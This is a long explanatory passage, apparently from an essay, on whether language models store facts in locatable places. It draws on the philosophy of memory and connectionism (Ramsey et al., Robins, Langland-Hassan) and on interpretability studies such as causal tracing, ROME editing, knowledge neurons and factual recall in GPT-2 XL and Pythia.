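The errors need not change the final answers. A further step that picks the permitted value nearest to the recalled one still chooses the right city for all three landmarks, though only narrowly for Big Ben (London is 2.7 away and Paris 3.0). But subtracting $v_1k_1^{\top}$ no longer fully erases the response to the Eiffel Tower's key. It leaves $(0,0.6)$, a remnant of London. Someone who didn't know the original value of Paris and read it out of the memory would get $(1,2.6)$, and would subtract some of London along with it.

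This resembles lookup in that a key goes in and its value comes out, but every association contributes to every answer, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the input key. The result looks like an ordinary table only when different keys have zero overlap.

### A network trained on sixteen propositions

A well-known argument in philosophy says that in networks like these there may be no fact of the matter about which piece of knowledge produced an answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, made it by training two small networks. ("Connectionism" is the study of the mind through artificial neural networks.)

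Ramsey and colleagues targeted a set of assumptions in common-sense psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They called it propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. We assume that someone can gain or lose a single belief. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that one belief can influence what someone thinks or does while another plays no part. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from the fact about the hotel, the fact about the train, or both, and we assume that one of these three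 explanations is correct.

Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 connections and five other adjustable constants. The researchers coded 16 propositions as strings of ones and zeros. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". A standard learning algorithm adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

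The trained network clearly retained something about all sixteen propositions. But every answer used many connections and several hidden units, each of which also contributed to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no distinct part of the network represented any one proposition, and that it made no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition had played a role in a given answer.

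They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences was the belief that fish have eggs. By contrast, in a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links, a common model of memory at the time, anyone could point to the piece that had been added. Both networks classed "Dogs have fur" as true, but the paper says that all the possible networks that do so form a "chaotically disjunctive set" when described in terms of their weights.

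Ramsey and colleagues concluded from this that if the best account of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, then beliefs as common sense conceives them don't exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory is actually like this.

The comparison of the two networks is weaker than it looks. Training normally starts from random weights, and networks with different starting weights usually end up differing in almost every weight, even if they learn exactly the same propositions. A better test would be to train the finished Network A further on "Fish have eggs" alone and study how its weights change. Even then, a change to every weight wouldn't settle the question, as the removal of Paris from $W$ shows.

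Another result is clearer evidence against lookup. Network A had learned that dogs have legs and that dogs and cats both have fur, paws and fleas. "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales" were not among its sixteen propositions, but it classed the first as true and the second as false. It had no entry to look up for either, so it must have computed both answers from what it had learned about other combinations.

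### Could the propositions be separate after all?

Critics told Ramsey and colleagues that separate coding can be hard to see. A word processor, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so nobody could find it by looking at the memory. Someone who knew the system well enough could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain such a hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought the critics had to show that such a code was likely, not merely possible.

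The four-weight memory partly meets that demand. It looks thoroughly mixed, yet each association is a separate term that we can remove. This is possible because its keys are at right angles, and Network A had nothing like them. The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each contain eight ones and share six of them. Four hidden units also provide at most four directions at right angles, for sixteen propositions. With 73 adjustable numbers, some change would probably reverse one answer and preserve the other fifteen. That alone wouldn't make the proposition separate, because the same change might also reverse the answer to "Cats have legs", which isn't one of the sixteen.

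Another suggestion was to identify a belief with the activity of the hidden units. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and every proposition had its own set of four values. Ramsey and colleagues answered that this activity is too brief to be a belief. You have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a network can have only one pattern of activity at a time. Their answer seems right, and it again depends on the distinction between weights and activations.

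So perhaps a belief is a lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last, but replied that in a network like theirs one disposition can't be separated from another. In that case nothing would correspond to Clouseau using his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel. Their reply holds only for networks in which the dispositions are inseparable. In $W$ the disposition to answer "Paris" and the disposition to answer "Rome" depend on the same weights, but we can remove one and keep the other. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a particular trained network resembles $W$ or Network A in this respect.

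Other critics questioned what follows about belief even if the associations in such networks can't be separated. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that a science can fail to vindicate our ordinary categories without showing them to be false. Quantum physics has no terms for tables and chairs, but it doesn't imply that there are none. Radu Bogdan argues that common-sense psychology was never a theory about the internal design of the mind, but a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, which can work well however the brain is organized. Both replies make belief easier to defend by reducing what it implies about mechanism. Someone who calls Network A's knowledge "stored" could also claim less about mechanism, but would then be claiming only that the network retains the knowledge.

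### Why a memory needs the right history

Robins's argument is about a person's memory of events, and it starts from the causal theory of memory that C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published in 1966. According to the theory, you remember an event you witnessed only if you picture it accurately and your experience of it caused that picture in the right way.

The words "in the right way" are meant to rule out cases like Kent's. Kent is in an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident then destroys Kent's memory of that whole period. Gray tells him the details of the first accident, and Kent later forgets this conversation but keeps the information. He can describe the first accident correctly and thinks he remembers it. His experience caused his description, since without it he would have had nothing to tell Gray. But most philosophers agree that Kent has relearned what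 happened and doesn't remember it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required that the experience leave a state in the person that helps cause his later recall. The second accident destroyed that state in Kent.

They also required that this state be a "structural analogue" of the event, roughly as a record's groove is an analogue of the music. This was meant to rule out cases like that of a man who is hypnotized at a party and left willing to believe anything. If someone later describes the party to him, he will accept the description because of a state he acquired there, but he won't be remembering. Many later philosophers, including Sven Bernecker in 2010 and Kourken Michaelian in 2011, found the requirement too specific and replaced the analogue with a distributed trace. Bernecker and Michaelian both relied on Sutton, who describes memories in such a system as "blended, not laid down independently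 once and for all".

Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, argues that the replacement doesn't work. Her argument has five steps:

1. To remember an event, a person must represent it because of a trace that the experience of that event produced.
2. A trace from the event and a trace from a later conversation about it can have the same content. Only their histories distinguish remembering from relearning.
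3. In a distributed memory, each event adjusts connections that other events also adjust, and it leaves no lasting mark of its own.
4. Such a memory therefore doesn't keep the histories of different traces apart.
5. So distributed traces can't do what the causal theory needs traces to do, and philosophers have to give up either the theory or the traces.

She illustrates the third step with a network whose units, unlike the hidden units in Network A, stand for things like "party", "wine" and "restaurant". A woman goes to a birthday party at a restaurant where there is wine, and for a short time the cue "party" brings back the right combination. The connections shift when she then drinks wine at a gallery opening and has a work dinner at a restaurant. Suppose the woman later recalls, correctly, that there was wine at the party. If she often goes to parties with wine, nobody can say which of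 them strengthened the connection that produced her answer.

Robins notes that many memory scientists favour distributed traces because blending explains so many errors of memory. She doesn't claim that these traces are unreal, and she leaves open the possibility that the causal theory must be abandoned instead.

The four-weight memory illustrates her point about relearning. If we add Paris, subtract it and add it again, the final weights are the same as if we had never subtracted it, so we couldn't use them to tell a Kent who remembers from one who has relearned.

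But an event can cause an answer even if the weights contain no record of the event. If nobody had ever put Paris into $W$, the Eiffel Tower's key would return $(0,0)$, so putting it there caused the answer, even though the weights don't show when or how often this happened. Robins often describes the problem as one of detecting or distinguishing an event's influence, which is a weaker claim than saying the event had no influence. Her party example is harder to answer this way. If twenty parties strengthened the link between "party" and "wine", removing any one of them would hardly weaken it, so it is no longer clear that the party in question made the difference.

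She also considers the suggestion that a trace is a disposition to form a representation, and asks what the disposition consists of. If it is a set of instructions for rebuilding the event, it looks like a separate representation after all. If it is a set of connection strengths, later events will gradually degrade it like any other.

### Two ways to keep the causal theory

Sutton and O'Brien (2023), in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, think traces can be distributed, have content and still fit the causal theory. They question whether remembering requires a unique and distinguishable causal line from one experience to one act of recall. Perhaps it requires only some causal connection and a suitable match between what the person experienced and now recalls.

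This fits how blended memories work, and some memory scientists use similarly loose criteria. Rugg and Renoult (2025) describe an active memory representation as a pattern of brain activity that at least partially matches the pattern from the original experience and is necessary for the memory to influence what the person thinks and does. A partially matching pattern could belong to more than one experience.

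But Kent now seems to count as remembering. His accident caused Gray's knowledge of it, which caused Kent's own description, and the content matches. In *Remembering and relearning*, Álvarez argues that if traces are shared among events, then some cases of relearning are cases of remembering. He thinks defenders of shared traces could add a rule to exclude Kent, but would have no reason for it except intuition. Michaelian has gone further and dropped the causal condition. He now holds that remembering is imagining one's own past using a system that reliably gets it right.

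Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, accepts that traces are shared and looks elsewhere for the causal link. He calls a trace "monogamous" if it serves the memory of only one event, and "promiscuous" if several events have shaped it and it helps to recall several. Promiscuous traces are like a theatre company's props, where the same kitchen table is used in many plays.

Langland-Hassan's evidence comes from his own cooking. He has made saag paneer, an Indian dish of spinach and cheese, only once, about six months ago, and he remembers doing it. He first made steel-cut oatmeal three months ago and has made it about once a week since. He can picture that first time accurately but can't remember it, and he thinks he would still remember it if he had never made oatmeal again. If the brain kept a separate recording of each occasion, making more oatmeal would just add recordings,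 and it would be odd for this to make the first one unavailable. If the brain instead reuses one set of props, each breakfast improves them, so he must have lost something else. Langland-Hassan suggests that he lost the belief that he has made oatmeal only once.

That belief can also supply the missing link. Cooking saag paneer led him to believe that he had cooked it once, and that belief lasted and now helps cause his recollection, wherever the kitchen props came from. Kent doesn't meet this condition because any such belief he now has comes from Gray. Langland-Hassan proposes a different link for events that happen often. A man who has locked his front door thousands of times can, for a while after locking it again, picture it locked more easily than usual. He takes this ease as a sign that he locked the door recently, and he wouldn't feel it if he hadn't.

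Langland-Hassan presents these as accounts of how the causal theory could be true, not as established psychology. The accounts also assume that a particular belief can last from one day to the next and then have its own effect, which Ramsey and colleagues said couldn't happen in a network like theirs. If the belief "I have made saag paneer once" is a change spread over connections that many other beliefs have also changed, Robins could ask about its history too. Langland-Hassan's reply works best if beliefs are more separable than traces of events, and he gives no independent reason to think they are. He argues that such a belief, unlike a prop, concerns a single event, but two beliefs with quite different contents can share every weight.

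### From remembered events to general facts

Michaelian and Robins (2018) note that most causal theorists since Martin and Deutscher have concentrated on memory for past events. Álvarez explicitly sets aside the recall of propositions such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". That is the kind of knowledge at issue when a language model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and Robins's first step doesn't hold for it. Someone who learned about Canberra at school, forgot it, and read it again in a newspaper yesterday doesn't just seem to know the capital of Australia, but knows it as well as anyone.

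Her argument therefore doesn't show that a transformer fails to store facts, even if every fact in it is thoroughly blended with others. It would apply to a claim that a model remembers a particular document from its training, because the weights might be the same if the information had come from somewhere else. If a fact appears in thousands of documents, what the model learned may not depend on any one of them.

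The third and fourth steps concern the weights and not the definition of remembering, so they could still be true of facts. But they are about whether associations have separate histories, while a claim about location is about whether they have separate effects. In $W$, we can remove Paris without disturbing Rome, even though we can't tell from the weights how Paris was added. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether someone can change its answer about one landmark without changing its other answers.

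## Editing the Eiffel Tower's location in a language model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) described a way to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of a single layer. The project's website shows the effect on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The edited model treated the tower as being in Rome when given a prompt about travelling to it from Berlin, and suggested places in Rome when given a prompt about nearby sights. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an edited model placing the tower right across from St Peter's Basilica.

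The team had searched for the place where the model recalls such facts, then made the edit there. They took the edit's success as evidence that the search had found the right place. A year later, a second team showed that the edit works just as well in layers where the search finds little sign of the fact.

### Keys and values in MLP layers

Much of the vocabulary in this research comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They proposed reading the first matrix of an MLP layer as a list of keys and the second as a list of matching values, with each neuron joining one key to one value. The better a key matches the token's vector, the more its value contributes to the layer's output. In a 16-layer model with 4,096 pairs per layer, they sampled 160 keys and gave graduate students the 25 training passages that activated each key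 most. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to text ending in "substitutes". But a typical input activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual pair's, so the pairs are not entries for single facts.

This makes the layer more like the small matrix with overlapping keys than like a table. Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares key-value pairs with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to pull overlapping features apart.

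### Tracing a fact through the model

Causal tracing, the search Meng and colleagues used, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the researchers run the model normally and save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. This obscures which landmark the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely. In the third, they add the noise again but reset one activation to its value from the first run and let the computation continue. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the answer depends on information in that activation.

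They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. On average, the model gave the right answer a probability of 27.0%, and noise cut this to about 8.5%. Restoring a single running vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in late layers, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them.

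Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately to see which mattered more. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They had to restore ten consecutive layers at a time to get these figures, because restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output usually did almost nothing. They concluded that the decisive information builds up across layers. Even the original evidence therefore pointed to a range of layers spanning about a fifth of the model.

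In another test of what the MLP layers do there, the team restored a running vector while holding the later MLP outputs for that token at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that the lowest-layer vectors mainly identify the landmark, and that the middle MLP layers turn this into information that favours "Seattle".

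Some facts didn't follow the usual pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". The second case looks more like a reasonable guess about anyone with a French title than knowledge of this woman, so it seems closer to reconstruction than lookup.

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that when the model processes the last token of a name, the middle MLP layers recall properties of the thing named, and attention in higher layers later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

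### Writing "Rome" over "Paris"

The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory, like the four-weight memory but far larger. To find the key, Meng and colleagues put the words "Eiffel Tower" after various short random texts and averaged the activations in the middle of the MLP layer at the last token of the name. To find the value, they searched for a vector that makes the model output "Rome" when the layer produces it at that token. The search also penalised changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model would still describe it as a tower.

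Then they changed the matrix so that the key $k_*$ returns the value $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys:

$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $Wk_*$ is the layer's current output for the tower, so the first bracket is the difference between the target output and the current one. The matrix $C$ describes how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that many other keys share.

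In the four-weight memory, $C$ drops out because the two keys are at right angles and have length one. The tower's key returns Paris, $(1,2)$, and we want it to return Rome, $(3,-1)$. The difference is $(2,-3)$, which we multiply by the tower's key, $(0.6,0.8)$, and add:

$$\begin{bmatrix}-1.8&2.6\\2&1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}1.2&1.6\\-1.8&-2.4\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-0.6&4.2\\0.2&-1.4\end{bmatrix}$$

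Both keys now return $(3,-1)$, so the edit has moved the tower to Rome and left the Colosseum there. The formula would have worked equally well whatever the tower's key had returned before the edit, even $(0,0)$, so an editor can make a layer produce "Rome" even if that layer did not contribute to "Paris".

To score such edits, the team built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. It should also succeed when the prompt has a different wording, and it should leave neighbours alone, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is correct. For the Eiffel Tower, a neighbour might be the Louvre. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements:

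| | New answer preferred | New answer preferred in other wordings | Old answer still preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Further training also inserted the new answers, but it often gave them to neighbouring subjects as well, which ROME mostly avoided. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, edits carried over to other wordings best when made at the last token of the name, around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this agreement as confirmation that the traced layers store the facts.

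### Does tracing show where to edit?

This agreement was between averages. Tracing and editing can both work best in the middle layers on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help in choosing where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the two fact by fact.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each through the model's 28 layers, restoring the activations of five MLP layers at a time. For many facts, the strongest effect was in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods normally use. The paper then edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time. This gave two measurements for each fact at each edited layer: how much of the lost probability came back when activations there were restored, and how close an edit there came to making the new answer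 certain.

If an edit works best where the fact is located, edit success should rise with the tracing result. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues could predict 94.7% of the variation in edit success from the choice of layer alone, 1.6% from the tracing result alone, and 94.8% from both together.

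The edit's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That left little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Success at almost every layer is also a problem for the claim that the edit works because it changes the right place. Tracing was hardly more useful for predicting success with other wordings, which varied more. The choice of layer predicted 27.9% of that variation, and adding the tracing result raised this to 30.3%.

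Hase and colleagues found that tracing was no better at predicting edit success for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This is evidence against one possible explanation for tracing's poor predictions, that most facts are spread so widely that an edit at any layer changes part of them.

They then made the editing task more like tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried four variants:

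- changing the answer to the one that the model gives when the subject is noisy
- making the correct answer less likely
- making the correct answer more likely
- making the model give the correct answer even though the subject is noisy

They tried all five tasks with ROME, its successor MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers, and constrained training of one layer or five. In these twenty combinations, adding the tracing result to the choice of layer never improved the prediction by more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in the last task, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. It added at most 0.3 points when the aim was to make the correct answer less likely, where knowing a fact's location ought to be especially useful.

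Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a different search method that sets activations to zero. They tested only short English prompts, and no model larger than GPT-J.

### How both results can be true

The residual stream is a running sum, so an edit can change the model's answer without changing the layers that supplied the original one. Suppose layers 3 to 8 together add 6 to the score for "Paris", and an editor makes layer 15 add 10 to the score for "Rome". If nothing else affects the two scores, softmax makes "Rome" about 55 times as likely as "Paris", even though layers 3 to 8 still add 6 to the score for "Paris". An edit before layer 3 can have a similar effect by changing the vector that layers 3 to 8 receive.

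Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME overrides the original information in this way. They write in summary, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They present this as a hypothesis and find it surprising, because later layers depend on what earlier ones add, so it should matter where information enters.

More recent evidence supports them. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), researchers used a few edited facts to train a mask over a small set of the model's weights. Applying the mask also restored the original answers for edited facts that were not used in its training. The paper proposes that the edit makes the model attend too strongly to certain tokens, which prevents it from retrieving the original fact. If so, "Paris" is still in the model but is not retrieved, much like the memories in the silent engrams of the amnesic mice.

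*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that a ROME edit leaves a recognisable pattern in the edited matrix, which can be used to identify the layer that was changed. But this locates only the change that produces "Rome", and the model's original answer, "Paris", may have come from somewhere else.

### Neurons, wordings and random places

Other researchers have looked for facts in much smaller parts of a model. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined a proposal by Damai Dai and colleagues that a fact depends on two to five "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers. Dai's method scores each neuron by how strongly the probability of the right answer responds as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value.

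Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar, using BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but such suppression reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases in the grammar tests. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, which often comes before plural nouns but is also correct before singular ones. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together as much as any rule of grammar.

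Because there are neurons for grammar, a short list of high-scoring neurons is weak evidence for a store of facts in particular, though there may still be neurons for facts. A more direct problem is that suppressing the high-scoring neurons has little effect, since the rest of the model can usually produce the answer without them.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME on GPT-2 XL. They edited the model to give Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They concluded that MLP weights contain patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge.

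That may be right about knowledge, but it is less clearly a problem for lookup. A phone book is a lookup table, even though it doesn't help someone who has only the number. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in one direction, so changing the reverse form of a fact takes a second edit.

Different wordings of the same question are a harder case for the view that a fact has one location. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for each fact's knowledge neurons several times, using a different wording each time. They measured overlap as the share of all the neurons found that appeared for more than one wording. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts fell below the paper's consistency threshold under all three search methods. The exact percentage depends on the threshold, but even the facts above it had an average overlap of only 16–19%.

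Chen and colleagues also tried to erase the inconsistent facts. When they set the weights for one wording's neurons to zero, erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 for that wording and 0.04 for the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score for the other wordings to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated answers intact fell to 0.50, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the neurons are tied to the wording of a query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects among them.

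The layer that causal tracing identifies also varies with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a tool for exploring how models recall facts and uses it to trace the Eiffel Tower's city with several prompts. The strongest effect was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a prompt that called it an iconic structure.

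A claim about where a model stores something also needs a comparison with other locations. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) made this comparison for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier researchers had trained probes to find the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting those heads' activations made the model more truthful, while shifting those of 16 random heads had much less effect. When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best change for each set of heads, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five for which editing that head alone was as effective as training the whole model.

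Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so this experiment doesn't directly test where a single fact is, but it does show how a successful edit can mislead. The first comparison seemed to single out the chosen heads only because the nudging method suited them better.

### The case for a location

Meng and colleagues never tied a fact to one particular layer, so the finding that neighbouring middle layers work equally well doesn't count against them. The place of an edit also matters in some respects. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the importance of the last token of the subject's name, where edits work better on average. When Meng and colleagues instead edited attention near the end of the prompt, the model learned the new sentence but didn't apply it to other wordings. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering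 Multi-hop Questions* that ROME edits generalise much worse in later layers. Some of the late-layer edits that counted as successes in Hase and colleagues' main comparison may therefore have taught the model little more than a sentence.

Tracing has also given broadly similar results in newer models. *Moir* (2026) reports traces for three model designs, each in a basic version and one trained to follow instructions. The traces for the two versions usually peaked in similar layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the important MLP layers were 2–8, with a peak at layer 4. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original traces on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3–10, where disabling MLP layers made the most difference compared with disabling attention.

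*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Two other search methods agreed closely with tracing. In LLaDA, edits worked best in the layers where tracing effects were strongest, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, edits worked well over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't conflict with the finding from GPT-J, because it compares layers and not individual facts. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) agrees with Hase, describing tracing as "not doing the work it appears to do" in choosing where to edit.

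The evidence is therefore better for locating a kind of computation than for locating a fact. In several models, early or middle MLP layers help turn a name into information about the thing it names. But the same layers do this for the Louvre and the Space Needle, so they aren't specific to one fact. The layer's response to one key is a better candidate for something specific to the Eiffel Tower. The neighbour scores show that an editor can change this response with little effect on similar subjects.

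### Facts that should have changed too

A language model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such related changes and reported that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reported that, after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly but only 12.5% of questions that required combining the new fact with another. The paper uses the term "orphaned facts" for edited facts that the model can recall but not reason with.

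He and colleagues identify two reasons for these failures, besides the poor generalisation of late edits. First, to name the tower's country, a model may have to arrive at "Rome" and then use later layers to get from Rome to Italy. An edit in a late layer leaves too few layers for that second step. Making redundant edits instead of a single one roughly doubled accuracy, raising it by at least 15.5 percentage points, but it also affected more unrelated answers. Second, the edited answer can be too strong, so the model outputs "Rome" even when the correct answer is something else.

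*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests for the second problem by inserting a statement into a model and then prompting it with the negation of that statement, or the reverse. An edited model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of" with "Rome" has learned to associate the tower with a word, regardless of what the sentence means. The experimenters found enough of this behaviour to conclude that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts.

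The editors may have found where the model keeps the tower's city, even if some computations that use the city didn't change, because the new city may have been written in a form that those computations can't use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives evidence that fine-tuning, the usual way to train an existing model further, has this problem. It trains the model to output "Rome" as an answer, but a question about the tower's country needs Rome as an intermediate result, linked to other information about the city that is already in the model. On 213 questions of this type per model, the fine-tuned models answered only about 30% correctly.

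The experimenters then took an unedited model's representation of the correct intermediate result and inserted it at one layer. The model could complete the second step only if they inserted it by the middle layers. Models edited with a new method, which writes facts in a form the second step can use, did better on these questions than unedited models did on the same chains with their original facts. Edits therefore fail to spread at least partly because of how editing methods write facts, so the failure is weaker evidence than it seemed about where the original facts were. To find out what form a fact normally takes, researchers have to follow an unedited fact through the layers as the model recalls it.

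## How a model recalls an athlete's sport

When a language model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", information has to travel from the name to the last token, "of", where the model computes its answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced this flow in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Most of the evidence for viewing recall as reconstruction comes from their results and those of several later studies.

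### From the name to the answer

Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens, over five or nine neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right answer. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it normally completed correctly. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which carry the relation ("plays the sport of"), cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token apparently receives the relation first and information about the person afterwards.

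The team multiplied the running vector at the name's last token by the matrix that normally produces scores for the next word, to see what the vector contained by then. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the top-scoring words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the person or thing named, not counting common words. In GPT-2 XL, removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

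The early MLP layers therefore add many facts about Montana at once. They can't select facts to suit the question, because the name comes first and the processing at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. The model has to pick out the right answer later. In 68% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token ranked the model's final answer above every other token. In the name's vector, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens.

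In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already linked part of the name to the answer. Some of the knowledge therefore seems to be in the attention weights, which ROME doesn't edit. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, as Geva and colleagues found, but that attention matters more in Qwen-based models. The order of the stages may be common to more models than the specific roles of the MLP and attention layers.

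### Three stages for 1,500 athletes

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain neuron by neuron how the early MLP layers get from a name to a sport. They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that did the task well, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For each athlete, the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

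The Google DeepMind team first removed as much of the model as it could without ruining the answers. Three stages remained:

1. Attention in the first two layers brings the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. MLP layers 2–6 turn the combined name into a vector that contains the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers, above all one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

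The first and last stages are simple. For two-token names, the first stage can be reduced to adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The last stage can be replaced by a fixed linear readout, built from the weights of the head in layer 16, which still gets 98% of the athletes right. With both stages simplified and only MLP layers 2–6 left between them, accuracy was about 85%. The rest of the prompt hardly mattered, since the readout usually still gave the right sport when the model received only a name, with no question.

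This left five MLP layers that receive the sum of two vectors and produce one of three sports. The layers have to respond to the combination of first and last names, not just add up evidence from each. If they only added, the basketball scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same total as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so high scores for the two real players would force a high score for at least one of the invented ones.

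A single neuron could do this by computing

$$\max(0,\ \text{Michael}+\text{Jordan}-1),$$

where each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Under the team's first hypothesis, many neurons of roughly this kind, each serving several athletes, recognise names in one step and add everything the model knows about the person. That would be fairly close to a table with an entry for each athlete.

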